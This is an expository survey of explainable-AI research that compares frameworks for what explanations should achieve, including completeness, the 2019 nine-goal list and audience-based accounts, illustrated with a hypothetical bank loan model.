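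The two goals conflict in large networks. ResNet, a network that classifies images, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single picture. A list of them all would be complete but unreadable. The example also shows that the definition of completeness is ambiguous, because it could refer to accuracy or to whether the explanation lets someone anticipate the network's behavior. The list is perfectly accurate, but a person couldn't use it to anticipate anything without a computer. Accuracy depends only on the explanation and the model, whereas anticipation also depends on the reader. The evaluations that Gilpin and colleagues suggest cover both, since they include testing whether people can predict what the model will do.

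Proxy models, which approximate a complicated model in a simpler form, fall between the full list and a one-line summary. DeepRED, for example, converts a deep network into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The trees match the network closely but can be very large.

Suppose the bank approximates its network $f$ with a list of rules $g$. It can measure how often the two agree on $n$ applications:

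$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)]$$

This resembles the formula for accuracy, but it compares the rules with the network's decisions instead of with what borrowers later did. The table gives invented figures for two methods of extracting rules.

| Number of rules | Method A matches the network | Method B matches the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 82% |
| 5 | 88% | 86% |
| 40 | 97% | 91% |

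With method A, the first four extra rules raise the match by 10 percentage points and the next 35 raise it by only 9. Method B looks better if the two are compared at one rule, but A looks better at five or 40. Gilpin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge a method along the whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness. They also want systems to offer more detailed descriptions to people willing to give up some simplicity. A loan officer might use the five rules every day, while an auditor might insist on the 40.

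The percentages can make a proxy look better than it is. If the network approves 75% of applicants, a rule that approves everyone matches it in 75% of cases and explains nothing, so 78% is a poor result. A proxy can also reach the same decision as the network for a different reason, as in Rudin's example of the simplified model that used race.

Some explanations have no such curve. A heat map that highlights parts of an image doesn't predict the network's output, so its overall match to that output can't be measured. Gilpin and colleagues suggest testing these explanations on a narrower task, such as detecting a particular bias. In one test, researchers trained several versions of a network on pictures with category names printed over them. They varied how reliable the names were, and only some versions learned to depend on the text. They then checked whether their explanation method, which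 looks for human concepts inside a network, registered the text strongly only in those versions. An explanation that passes is complete enough to reveal the bias, even if it leaves out almost everything else about the network.

### What medicine adds

Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017), in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, focus on medicine. Their main requirement is that doctors be able to understand and retrace a machine's decision on demand, especially where a system might overrule them. They accept that a short explanation could be enough during a consultation, provided that someone can retrace the full decision later for teaching, research or a court case. On this view, completeness depends partly on whether people can get the full explanation when they need it.

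Medical data creates further requirements. A scan, measurements of a patient's genes or proteins, and written notes may all contribute to one result, so an explanation that covers only the scan could miss what decided it. Doctors need reasons they can verify, and imprecise ones will distract them. Holzinger and colleagues also want doctors to understand the causes behind the patterns a model has learned, as the pneumonia team had to do with asthma. The law adds to the demand for explanations, because written medical reports are legally binding and new European data rules were about to take effect. The paper is a research agenda, so its claims about what doctors need are arguments rather than trial findings.

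One idea on the agenda is to train a second network to write explanations for the first. Holzinger and colleagues admit that nothing guarantees that the reasons in these explanations will correlate with those the first network used. A separate reasoning engine has the same weakness.

They also point out that human experts are often unable, and sometimes unwilling, to explain their decisions. Requiring a machine's decisions to be retraceable on demand may therefore hold it to a higher standard than human experts. That seems defensible for a model that advises on thousands of patients, because a single hidden flaw could harm many of them.

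### The doctor who simplifies

Gilpin and colleagues require completeness, while Doran and colleagues leave it off their list of traits and doubt that it is desirable. They imagine that a doctor explaining a complex diagnosis might build on the patient's own incomplete and possibly inaccurate ideas, or leave out worrying details that have no bearing on the treatment. They think an AI system might reasonably do the same.

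Gilpin and colleagues call it "fundamentally unethical" to present a simplified description in order to increase trust if users can't understand its limitations. They consider it worse if someone has optimized the explanation to hide undesirable features of the system. They also cite Herman's warning that people prefer simple descriptions, so developers who rely on human ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

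Knowing the audience helps decide how much detail an explanation should give, but not whether a simplified explanation may contain falsehoods. Doran and colleagues want the same doctor to give other doctors a technical account that links the symptoms and test results to the diagnosis. The patient's version and the colleague's version are then two points on the curve, which Gilpin and colleagues could accept. But the patient is the person least able to tell what the short version leaves out, and if the doctor simplifies partly to win the patient's trust, the ethical objection applies.

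In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), a follow-up by one of the three researchers behind the doctor example, Besold and Uckelman argue that an explanation need only approximate the truth. For example, successive models of the atom explained more and more, although physicists later replaced them. An explanation must also, in their view, be relevant to the purpose of the question and enable the hearer to act in a more informed way. Besold and Uckelman require an AI system's explanations to be sufficiently accurate and truthful, but they set aside the disputed question of how much truth is enough. They also require that users feel their search for an explanation is over, although a persuasive falsehood could produce the same feeling.

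*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) draws a more useful distinction between omitting detail, describing the model more coarsely, and inventing reasons in explanations meant for professional decisions. Omitting detail makes an explanation less complete, but it doesn't reduce fidelity as long as what remains is true of the model. A coarser description is also acceptable if it preserves the structure relevant to the decision and makes clear that it is an approximation. Giving reasons that the model doesn't support is never acceptable. The higher the stakes, the less detail an explanation may omit. The distinction is a conceptual argument that the paper's interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts didn't test, although some of the experts worried about invented reasons.

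By this standard, the doctor may leave out irrelevant details but may not confirm a patient's mistaken belief about the illness. Hansen and Rieger report that XPLAIN's explanations sometimes included "white lies" to make learning smoother, which would fail the standard. The bank could show an applicant the five-rule list if it said that the list was an approximation. It should first check that the list and the network reach the same decision for that applicant, because the two differ in 12% of cases with method A.

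True statements can still mislead through what they omit. Suppose the applicant's debts and postcode both counted towards the refusal, but the bank mentions only the debts. The applicant never learns about the postcode, the factor most likely to be discriminatory. Meske and colleagues let experts in the field and the organization using the system decide which factors an explanation must always include, but a bank with something to hide shouldn't make that decision alone. Gilpin and colleagues object to explanations that hide undesirable features, which covers this case better, so a standard for simplification needs both rules.

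### Whether there is one explanation to complete

Asking for a complete explanation seems to assume that there is one explanation to be complete about. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, note that explanations are almost never unique, as the many possible counterfactuals for one refusal show. Mattioli and colleagues examined the papers that introduced well-known XAI methods and sorted the methods by whether their inventors assumed that an explanation exists and how far people can come to know it. They describe four positions:

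- An explanation exists and people can recover it fully from the model. Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, belong here.
- An explanation exists, but people can know it only from a limited standpoint. LIME belongs here because it describes the model only near one case.
- Explanations exist only as human constructions. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a model's output score among the parts of the input, and its inventors defended it mainly by showing that the results looked right.
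- Explanations exist only in relation to something else. Integrated gradients, for example, explains an input by comparing it with a chosen reference input.

The choice of reference can reverse an explanation. Suppose a credit score rises by one point for every £1,000 of income. For a linear score like this, integrated gradients attributes $w(x-x')$ points to income, where $w$ is the weight and $x$ and $x'$ are the applicant's income and the reference income, in thousands of pounds. An income of £30,000 adds 30 points if the reference is zero, but subtracts 20 if the reference is £50,000, perhaps the average among approved applicants. Both answers are correct for the same model and applicant.

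Explanations can be relative without being a matter of opinion. The distance to London depends on where the journey starts, but anyone who knows the starting point can check it. Mattioli and colleagues accept that an explanation could be both complete and relative. They are less convincing when they say that methods from one position may not suit a field founded on another, such as medicine. Some of the boundaries they draw between positions are weak. For example, they place counterfactuals in the second group and integrated gradients in the fourth, although both compare the actual input with an alternative. They concede that the line between positions isn't always clear, and that later researchers may justify a method on different grounds from its inventors.

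Explanations can also differ because the data is limited or noisy, which is a separate problem from the choice of reference. Hansen and Rieger recommend a technique from brain imaging in which researchers repeatedly split the data, produce an explanation from each part and measure how much the results vary. If the reference stays the same but income counts against the applicant in one half of the bank's records and in their favour in the other, the bank has an unreliable explanation rather than two valid ones.

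A description of the whole model can be complete, though authors disagree about what it must include. Gilpin and colleagues include only the network's parameters and operations, while Mattioli and colleagues add the training data. An answer to "Why was this loan refused?" can't be complete until someone specifies what to compare the refusal with. An applicant who plans to reapply might want a comparison with people who had similar debts and got the loan. An auditor who suspects discrimination would want one with an otherwise identical applicant from another postcode. The bank could give each of them a true and complete answer, and the two answers might have nothing in common.

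## The nine-goal list of 2019

An auditor and a refused applicant need different explanations because they have different goals. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues drew nine goals of XAI research from their survey of about 400 contributions. They gave each goal a main audience, listed works that pursue it, and proposed the goals as a first criterion for classifying the surveyed papers.

The table below orders the goals by the number of works listed for each. Domain experts are people who know the field where a model is used, such as doctors or loan officers.

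| Goal | What the explanation should do | Main audience | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Give people information about the problem and the model's inner relations, so that they can connect its output to their own decision | Everyone | 111 |
| Transferability | Show where a model's limits lie, so that people can reuse the model or what it has learned | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
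| Accessibility | Let end users without technical training help improve and develop a model | Product owners, managers, users affected by decisions | 31 |
| Confidence | Tell people how stable and reliable a model is in the conditions where it works | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | Show what produced a result, so that people can look for bias and unfair treatment | Users affected by decisions, regulators | 14 |
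| Trustworthiness | Give people confidence that a model will act as intended | Domain experts, users affected by decisions | 9 |
| Interactivity | Let users adjust a model and interact with it | Domain experts, users affected by decisions | 8 |
| Causality | Suggest or support cause-and-effect relations among the variables in the data | Domain experts, managers and executives, regulators | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | Show what a model has stored, so that people can assess the risk to privacy | Users affected by decisions, regulators | 1 |

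The numbers come from counting the references in the published table, which lists one work twice under informativeness. A work can appear under several goals, so the nine rows hold 246 entries but only 134 different works, about a third of those in the survey. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss many other works without assigning them a goal, including SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

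### Lipton's five goals and four additions

Trustworthiness, causality, transferability, informativeness and fairness all appear in Lipton's list, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define some of them differently. Lipton used transferability for a model's ability to work under unfamiliar conditions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also use it for people applying what they learned from one model to another problem. In describing their count, they also include works aimed at improving a model's performance, which Samek and colleagues treat as a separate purpose. A developer who wants to correct the bank's network and one who wants to use it in another country would therefore be pursuing the same goal.

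Informativeness changed more. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues start, like Lipton, from a person who uses the model for advice. The problem a model solves differs slightly from the one its user faces, so the user needs information to relate the two. But they report that in most of the works, researchers wanted to extract information about the model's inner relations, often as a set of simpler rules. An explanation can help a user decide without revealing those relations, as in Lipton's example of the diagnostic model that only pointed to similar past cases. We therefore can't tell from the figure of 111 how many researchers wanted to help someone decide.

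The 2019 list defines fairness more narrowly than Lipton did. Lipton's discussion of fairness included people's ability to contest decisions, whereas the 2019 definition covers the search for bias and the ethical analysis of a model. No goal on the list specifically covers a loan applicant who wants to correct a wrongly recorded income or qualify next year. The closest is informativeness, which applies to every audience.

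The other four goals are confidence, accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. Confidence comes partly from Lipton, who treated confidence in a model's performance as one meaning of trust. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues make it a separate goal and describe it as a generalization of robustness and stability. They reason that an unstable model can't produce trustworthy interpretations, so an explainable model should include information about its reliability.

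Accessibility and interactivity both concern what people can do to a model. Six of the eight works listed under interactivity also appear under accessibility. Moore and Paris had already asked for explanation through dialogue in 1991, but in the 2019 version of interactivity, users should be able to change the model as well as question it.

Privacy awareness covers both a benefit and a danger of explanations. An explanation could reveal that a model holds private information from its training data, which might otherwise go unnoticed. But an outsider who manages to explain the same model might learn things about the people in the data. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call this goal almost forgotten. The only work they list for it is a 2017 law article by Edwards and Veale, whose title calls a right to an explanation "probably not the remedy you are looking for".

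### Why trust comes sixth

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report that several authors consider trustworthiness the primary aim of an explainable model. Yet their table lists only nine works for that goal, or 7% of the total, a share they note is small. Separating trustworthiness from confidence doesn't explain the low count, because the two goals together have 22 works, still fewer than accessibility.

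One likely reason so few papers are listed under trust is that the survey counts the goals researchers wrote down. When Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss causality, they refer to papers that "state it explicitly as their goal". Someone who extracts rules from a neural network might write that the rules show what the network has learned, without adding that a bank could then decide whether to trust it. Many researchers could therefore hope to help people decide whether to trust a model without stating that as a goal.

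The counts also depend on which works were chosen. The table includes a 1987 paper on simplifying decision trees, a well-known system for captioning images, and a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean on compressing a group of models into one. Such papers have obvious uses in XAI, but the researchers who wrote them had little reason to discuss what explanations are for. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe the database search behind their graph of yearly publications, but they don't explain how they chose the 134 works. The counts are decent evidence that these researchers seldom named trust as a goal, but weak evidence of how much the field as a whole cared about it.

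The size of the informativeness row is a bigger problem for a classification. The row holds 83% of the works, including 45 that have no other goal and 38 of the 50 works under transferability. This is hard to avoid because extracting information about a model's inner relations is close to the survey's own definition of explainable AI, so assigning a paper to informativeness adds little to calling it an XAI paper.

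The list omits compliance with regulation, although the paper describes it, in the caption to a diagram of audiences, as one of two goals that prevail across all of them. The other, understanding the model, corresponds fairly well to informativeness. Samek and colleagues had listed compliance in 2017, and the 2019 table cites their paper under transferability, informativeness and confidence.

### The table against its sources

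Barredo Arrieta and colleagues don't say who assigned the works to goals, what wording qualified a paper for a goal, or whether a second person reached the same result. Readers can check the assignments only by comparing the rows with papers whose goals are known.

Lipton appears under trustworthiness, transferability, informativeness, confidence and fairness, but not under causality, which is one of Lipton's five desiderata. This looks like a mistake. Earlier in the survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite four works, including Lipton's, for a group of purposes that includes causality, but none of the four is in the causality row.

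The list includes Doshi-Velez and Kim only under informativeness. One of their five scenarios is ethics, so there is a good case for listing them under fairness too. They also discuss trust and causality. The list also omits Holzinger and colleagues from causality, although they wanted doctors to understand the causes behind a model's patterns.

The list of nine goals does not include Gilpin and colleagues, although Barredo Arrieta and colleagues credit their work as one of four that tried to define the goals. This may not be an oversight, because Gilpin's two criteria, interpretability and completeness, have no equivalent among the nine. If so, the list leaves out a whole approach to what explanations should achieve. The list includes Doran and colleagues under trustworthiness and fairness, but they treated both as external traits that depend partly on the user.

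The table does not fully match the text beside it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a 2015 report by Kim and co-authors for the view that trust is the primary aim, but they list the report under no goal. They cite works on stability when they define confidence, but leave them out of the confidence row. They also leave the two works they cite on exposing biased data out of the fairness row. They call the works on accessibility a "minor subset" in the same paragraph where they rank accessibility third.

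These omissions matter more for goals with few papers listed. Adding Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim, and Holzinger and colleagues to causality would raise its count from 7 to 10, above trustworthiness at 9. Restoring the report by Kim and co-authors would then raise trustworthiness to 10 as well. The order of the less common goals is therefore unreliable, but no plausible correction would move informativeness from first place.

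The table includes two 2016 papers on LIME by the same three researchers. Both appear under transferability, informativeness and accessibility, but only *Why Should I Trust You?* appears under trustworthiness. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* presents the same method but may say less about trust. If so, the table classifies papers by what they emphasize, and a method's goals can change with how it is written up.

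### Nine names for different kinds of thing

Two readers who agreed on all nine definitions could still disagree about what to look for when examining the bank's network, because some definitions describe the network and others describe people. Stability and transferability are properties of a model regardless of what anyone knows about it, while informativeness depends on what someone learns. Interactivity is a feature that a designer builds in, and it might help a person reach almost any of the other goals.

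Barredo Arrieta and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that a model can be trustworthy or transferable without being explainable. The bank's network might work well in another region while remaining a black box. An explanation wouldn't improve its performance there, but it could help the bank's data scientists predict where the network will fail. That would be an effect on people, which the bank could test by comparing their predictions with the results.

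The 2019 paper's claim that trustworthiness should certainly be a property of any explainable model is less convincing. The readable rules in the pneumonia project were valuable because they showed that a model was not trustworthy. If every explainable model had to be trustworthy, explanations could never reveal that a model was untrustworthy.

Confidence and trustworthiness are hard to separate because each is defined in terms of the other. Trustworthiness is the "confidence of whether a model will act as intended", and confidence matters because unstable models can't give "trustworthy interpretations". If a trivial change in an application moves the applicant from high risk to low risk in the bank's network, one reader could call this a failure of confidence and another a failure of trustworthiness. Only two works appear in both rows, so whoever sorted them had some distinction in mind,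 but it isn't clear from the definitions.

Fairness is several goals under one name. Later in the survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe three criteria for comparing how a model treats different groups. For two groups of loan applicants, A and B, they come out as follows:

- Independence: the bank approves the same share of each group, so $P(\text{approved}\mid A)=P(\text{approved}\mid B)$.
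- Separation: equal opportunity holds for people who would repay, and those who would not also have the same chance of approval in both groups.
- Sufficiency: approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, so $P(\text{repays}\mid\text{approved},A)=P(\text{repays}\mid\text{approved},B)$.

Suppose 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, and a perfect model approves exactly those people. It makes no errors in either group and everyone it approves repays, so separation and sufficiency hold. But it approves the two groups at different rates, so independence fails. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that a model can't meet all three criteria at once, so a paper listed under "fairness" could be using any of three incompatible standards.

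The 2019 survey also says that explainability can be considered the capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness". That is too strong, because the survey itself cites work showing that post-hoc methods can produce fair-looking explanations for unfair black boxes.

*Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) sorts the desired properties in the literature by what each one describes, which makes the mixture of categories in the 2019 list easier to see. Informativeness concerns whether people can understand an interpretation. Trust, like fidelity and robustness, is a requirement on the algorithm that produces the interpretation. Causality depends on the model's reasoning, while fairness, transferability and privacy are standards for the model itself. Accountability, which the 2019 list lacks, applies to the whole system.

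On this view, an algorithm is trustworthy if it properly reveals why a model made its decisions, whether or not the decisions were right. An algorithm that faithfully explained a discriminatory network would therefore count as trustworthy. The network itself would not be trustworthy in the 2019 sense, because it doesn't act as the bank intended. Li and colleagues' groups overlap, since transparency appears in two of them, but the sorting shows why the nine goals can't share a single test. An evaluator would have to question people for one goal, examine an algorithm for another and measure the model's errors for a third.

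Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give no reasons for the audiences they assign to each goal. "Users affected by model decisions" could mean the loan officer, who uses the network, or the applicant, whom the decision affects. Fairness has no technical audience, although elsewhere in the survey the model's designer uses XAI to find hidden correlations that cause discrimination.

### How later authors used the list

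Barredo Arrieta and colleagues presented the list as a first attempt, and it was useful as one. They added goals for the people a system affects, who fitted DARPA's definition poorly, and recognized that one piece of research can have several goals. They also published the references for every row of the table, without which others could not have found its errors.

In an early objection to the list, Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020) repeat all nine goals in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* and describe such accounts of XAI as "wishful thinking", because they state desirable properties without deriving them from higher principles. They imagine a complete scientific theory of cancer, which would be so mathematical that doctors without special training would find it as opaque as a black box. Even a perfect XAI system could not prevent this.

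The complaint that the 2019 list lacks a derivation is fair. Lipton at least explained why people ask for interpretations, whereas the list collects goals from the literature and gives no reason why there should be nine. The cancer example is a weaker objection. It shows that doctors may never understand a complete theory, but many goals require much less understanding. A loan applicant can find out that the bank recorded the wrong income without understanding the network or the economics of default.

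Later surveys used different parts of the list. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) review more than 50 surveys and cite the 2019 work for the motives behind XAI. They classify methods by their traits and leave the analysis of particular users' goals to others. They count a system as interactive if a person can explore its reasoning step by step or adapt the system. A chat program that answered questions about the bank's network would qualify even if nobody could change the network. It might not qualify under the 2019 definition, which has users "tweak and interact with the models".

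*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) turns the flat list into a hierarchy with trustworthiness at the top. Explainability, stability, responsibility and human-centred design contribute to trustworthiness. Fairness is a requirement for responsibility, and interactivity is part of human-centred design. This hierarchy would fit the low count for trust in 2019, since researchers could contribute to trust by working on a goal below it. But it is a proposal about how the concepts relate, not evidence that the researchers of 2019 saw their work that way.

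*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025), a later survey by one of the 2019 authors, keeps the definition of explainable AI that begins with the audience. For language models, however, Herrera organizes the account around qualities of explanations, namely faithfulness, truthfulness, plausibility and contrastivity. Herrera also includes contestability, one of the goals missing from the 2019 list, among the purposes that explanations should serve.

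Braham, Ruddock and Hardin (2025), in *Generating and leveraging explanations of AI/ML models in materials and manufacturing research*, come closer to using the list as a classification. They keep five of the nine goals, the same five Lipton originally listed, and set out to mark which goal each of their examples addresses. In one example, they used a model that predicts alloy hardness and changed which crystal phases were present in a single alloy while holding everything else fixed. The predicted hardness rose with phases that metallurgists already associate with hard alloys. They label this example causality because the model's behaviour supports a known physical mechanism, but they warn that correlated features can mislead such an analysis.

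Braham and colleagues find that early uses of XAI in their field mostly served informativeness and causality. Causality was only the eighth most common of the nine goals in 2019, so how often a goal appears seems to depend a good deal on who is doing the research. A low count also doesn't show that a goal is unimportant. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) argues that XAI can't be rigorous or valid without causality.

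The definitions are still changing. Braham and colleagues define a trustworthy model as one that behaves consistently for similar inputs, which is close to the 2019 list's definition of confidence. Combining their labels with the earlier counts would therefore mix different concepts.

Privacy awareness has a single reference in the 2019 list. Research on it has grown since, but only on the danger described in the 2019 definition. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews work on how explanations can expose private data, including through deliberate misuse, and on ways to prevent it. This research aims to keep explanations from revealing too much, so it fits awkwardly in a list of what people hope to gain from explanations.

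The closest recent copy of the list is in *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which sets out seven of the nine goals for neural networks that handle radio signals, leaving out accessibility and interactivity. The paper gives each goal a concrete use. For fairness, an explanation might show that a scheduler systematically denies resources to users at the edge of a cell to raise total capacity. For privacy, it might identify features of a Wi-Fi signal that reveal who is in a room, so that engineers can mask them.

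Xiao and colleagues also correct two of the definitions. They reject the claim that every explainable model should be trustworthy, warning that a model can be explainable but untrustworthy and so encourage misplaced trust. They define confidence as a model's estimate of its own certainty, which ought to match its accuracy. If a receiver reports 90% certainty for a set of signals, it should decode about 90% of them correctly, and when its certainty is low it can request the signal again. Engineers can measure confidence in this sense and distinguish it from trustworthiness. But a model can report its certainty without explaining anything, so it is doubtful whether this kind of confidence is a goal of explanation.

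They changed the audiences much less. Six of the seven goals keep their 2019 audiences, and only the audience for informativeness changed, from everyone to domain experts, managers and regulators. Keeping the old audiences can produce odd matches. Their example for causality is working out whether a data packet was lost because the signal faded or because another transmission interfered, so that the system can choose a better way of encoding the next one. An engineer could use that explanation immediately, but the table also assigns the goal to executives and regulators, who would rarely need to know why a packet was lost.

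## Goals sorted by who needs the explanation

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues listed goals and then attached audiences to them. Other researchers begin with the people involved with a system and ask what each of them wants from an explanation. This approach is useful for showing how the needs of an applicant refused by a bank differ from a regulator's, but less useful for deciding which of their wants the bank ought to meet.

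### Seven aims for recommendations

Some early work of this kind concerns recommender systems, which suggest products such as books or films to customers. Tintarev and Masthoff (2007), in *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems*, identify seven benefits that explaining a suggestion could have:

- Transparency: the customer learns how the system works.
- Scrutability: the customer can tell the system that it is wrong.
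- Trust: the customer gains confidence in the system.
- Effectiveness: the customer makes better decisions.
- Persuasiveness: the customer becomes more inclined to try or buy the item.
- Efficiency: the customer decides faster.
- Satisfaction: the customer finds the system easier or more enjoyable to use.

All seven aims are effects on the customer, but customers may not want all of them. Persuasiveness, for example, mainly benefits the shop. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff warn that the aims can be incompatible, so evaluators need to state which one they are investigating.

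Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, tested whether explanations that promote a book also help people judge it. Participants rated a recommended book after seeing only the explanation, with the title and author hidden, then rated it again after looking at information about the book itself. An explanation that promotes the book should produce a high first rating, while one that helps people judge it should produce a first rating close to the second.

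Participants overestimated the book when they saw a chart of how customers with similar tastes had rated it. Their two ratings were closer when the explanation listed words from the book's description or pointed to their own earlier ratings. Someone who measured only how much people wanted the book would have chosen the chart. Participants didn't read the books before the second rating, so the experiment shows how closely ratings based on an explanation match ratings based on fuller information, but not whether people enjoyed what they chose.

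A bank would face the same conflict if it explained why it recommended a particular loan. An explanation that got more people to sign would please the sales team, even if many of those people would have been better off borrowing less.

### From information to a satisfied want

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) describes how an explanation is supposed to give people what they want. It calls a person's interests, expectations, needs and demands regarding a system "desiderata". An explainability approach, such as a post-hoc method, provides information. The person works through it and comes to understand the system better, which affects how far the desiderata are satisfied.

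In the loan example, a method might find that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and the bank might put this in a letter. If the applicant understands the letter, they can decide whether to reapply. Langer and colleagues stress that explanations achieve every other goal through understanding.

Context affects how well people understand the information and how much that understanding helps them. A loan officer with two minutes per file will learn less from a list of reasons than one with an hour. People usually need to understand more when money or legal rights are at stake. They are also more likely to want reasons after a bad result, so the bank's letter may matter far more to a refused applicant than to a successful one.

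Langer and colleagues divide the satisfaction of a desideratum into two facets. The substantial facet is whether the system has the property that someone wants, such as fairness. The epistemic facet is whether that person can tell how far the system has it. If an explanation shows a regulator that the bank's network penalizes certain postcodes, the regulator can assess the network's fairness, but the network is no fairer until someone retrains or replaces it.

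The facets differ greatly for fairness but almost coincide for some other desiderata. For example, a loan officer who understands a recommendation better can judge how much independence they have and can also decide more independently.

Feeling that a decision is fair satisfies neither facet. Langer and colleagues cite a study by Kizilcec in which information about a system changed people's views of its fairness only when the outcome had violated their expectations. An applicant might feel better about a refusal after reading the bank's letter but still be unable to tell whether the decision was fair.

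The account of trust is less consistent. Langer and colleagues say that better understanding can satisfy the epistemic facet of trust but harm the substantial one, because someone who discovers a system's weaknesses may trust it less. But they define the desideratum in their table as calibrating *appropriate* trust, so a loan officer who comes to trust a bad model less has had that desideratum satisfied.

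The model is most useful when an explanation fails, because researchers can work backwards through the model to find out why. If a regulator can't tell whether the network is fair, they may have misunderstood good information, in which case the bank could present it differently. Or the information may have been about income when the regulator needed to know about postcodes, and the bank may need another method to find that out. If the regulator understands the network and finds it unfair, a better explanation won't help.

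### Twenty-nine desiderata and few tests

Langer and colleagues distinguish five audiences: users, developers, affected parties, regulators and deployers. Deployers are the people who decide to put a system into use, such as a bank's management. They want the system to comply with the law and staff to accept it.

Langer and colleagues compiled a table of 29 desiderata and the audiences most likely to hold them, based on a search that found more than 100 publications. The table lists 13 for users, including efficiency, satisfaction and scientific insight. It lists only three specifically for affected parties: fairness, morality and informed consent. Security is listed for everyone. No entry covers an applicant's wish to contest a refusal or get a different result next year.

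When a paper named no audience, Langer and colleagues chose one themselves, mostly by common sense, which may explain some odd assignments. For example, they assign privacy to users but not to affected parties, although the bank's network processes the applicant's data and not the loan officer's. They also acknowledge that some of the 29 names may refer to the same thing, and that different authors may use the same name for different things.

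The table also records whether anyone tested the claim that XAI helps with each desideratum. Trust has 78 papers, more than twice as many as any other entry:

| Evidence that XAI helps with trust | Papers |
|---|---|
| No empirical test | 67 |
| Positive result | 2 |
| Mixed result, for example some explanations worked and others had no effect | 3 |
| Inconclusive result, for example no statistically significant effect | 6 |

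Trust ranked far lower in the 2019 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, partly because they recorded the goals that papers pursued, while Langer and colleagues included any paper that claimed XAI could contribute to trust.

Only 2 of the 11 tests were clearly positive, which is weak support for the field's most popular claim. Small experiments can easily miss a real effect, so the tally isn't good evidence that explanations have no effect. It also leaves out later experiments on trust.

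An experiment can miss an improvement in calibrated trust if it measures only average trust. Suppose a model is right in 75% of cases, and loan officers follow its advice 70% of the time whether it is right or wrong. After seeing explanations, they follow it in 80% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. Their average reliance is

$$0.75\times 0.80+0.25\times 0.40=0.70$$

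The average hasn't changed, although the officers now use the model much better.

Other desiderata have even less evidence. For fairness, 31 of 34 papers contain no test. The table lists no test for 15 of the 29 desiderata, including safety, privacy and legal compliance. The table therefore mainly records what researchers believed explanations could do for people.

### Roles and the questions that come with them

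Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort people by their role in relation to a system, and use a loan as one of their examples. Creators build or own the system. Operators enter data and receive the results, as a bank clerk might. Executors make decisions based on those results. The loan applicant is a decision-subject, and earlier borrowers whose records trained the model are data-subjects. Examiners audit or investigate the system.

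In this framework, creators want to understand a system well enough to improve it, and executors want to make good decisions. Decision-subjects may be curious, or may want to challenge or change a decision, a wish that is missing from Langer and colleagues' table.

Data-subjects rarely appear in lists of audiences, but they have questions too. A former borrower who asks the bank to delete their record might want to know how that would affect its model. A neural network would behave as before until the bank retrained it, but a model that compares each applicant with stored cases would change immediately.

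Examiners need explanations of past decisions. If a bank has retrained its network since refusing an applicant, explaining the new network may not show why the applicant was refused. Tomsett and colleagues therefore want systems to either store their explanations or be able to reproduce them exactly.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses these roles to work out what kind of explanation each person needs. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if they don't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the things a person could cite to explain what the system does. The same network can therefore be transparent to one person and opaque to another, and he suggests speaking of many black box problems instead of one.

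To separate these problems, Zednik borrows four questions from David Marr's account of how scientists explain vision and other mental abilities:

- What is the system doing? The answer describes which outputs it gives for which inputs.
- Why does it do that? The answer relates those inputs and outputs to the world.
- How does it do it? The answer describes the steps between input and output.
- Where does it happen? The answer identifies the hardware that carries out the steps.

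"Why" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Let $f$ be the function the bank's system uses to compute a risk score from the values entered, and let $f'$ be the real relationship between applicants' circumstances and default. Describing $f$ answers a what-question, but answering a why-question requires identifying $f'$ and showing that $f$ follows it.

A clerk mostly asks what-questions, such as whether to enter a date of birth with the year first. An executor has to know that a score of 0.794 means high risk, which is a why-question because it concerns what the number represents in the world. An examiner asks whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. Developers ask how-questions because they need to know which intermediate steps to change. Where-questions usually interest engineers, but applicants and regulators may also ask them when data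 crosses borders, since countries regulate data storage differently.

Zednik illustrates the gap between "what" and "why" with a story, which he considers probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks showed sunny weather and all those of enemy tanks showed clouds, so the network classified them correctly based on the sky. A heat map that highlighted clouds would have exposed the problem. But heat maps answer why-questions only when people recognize what they highlight, and networks often rely on patterns that nobody has a name for.

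Answering how-questions requires methods that examine a network's internal steps. For example, Bau and co-authors studied a network that generated pictures of churches and found units that corresponded to trees. When they switched those units off, trees disappeared from the pictures. Developers can use such knowledge to remove unwanted features.

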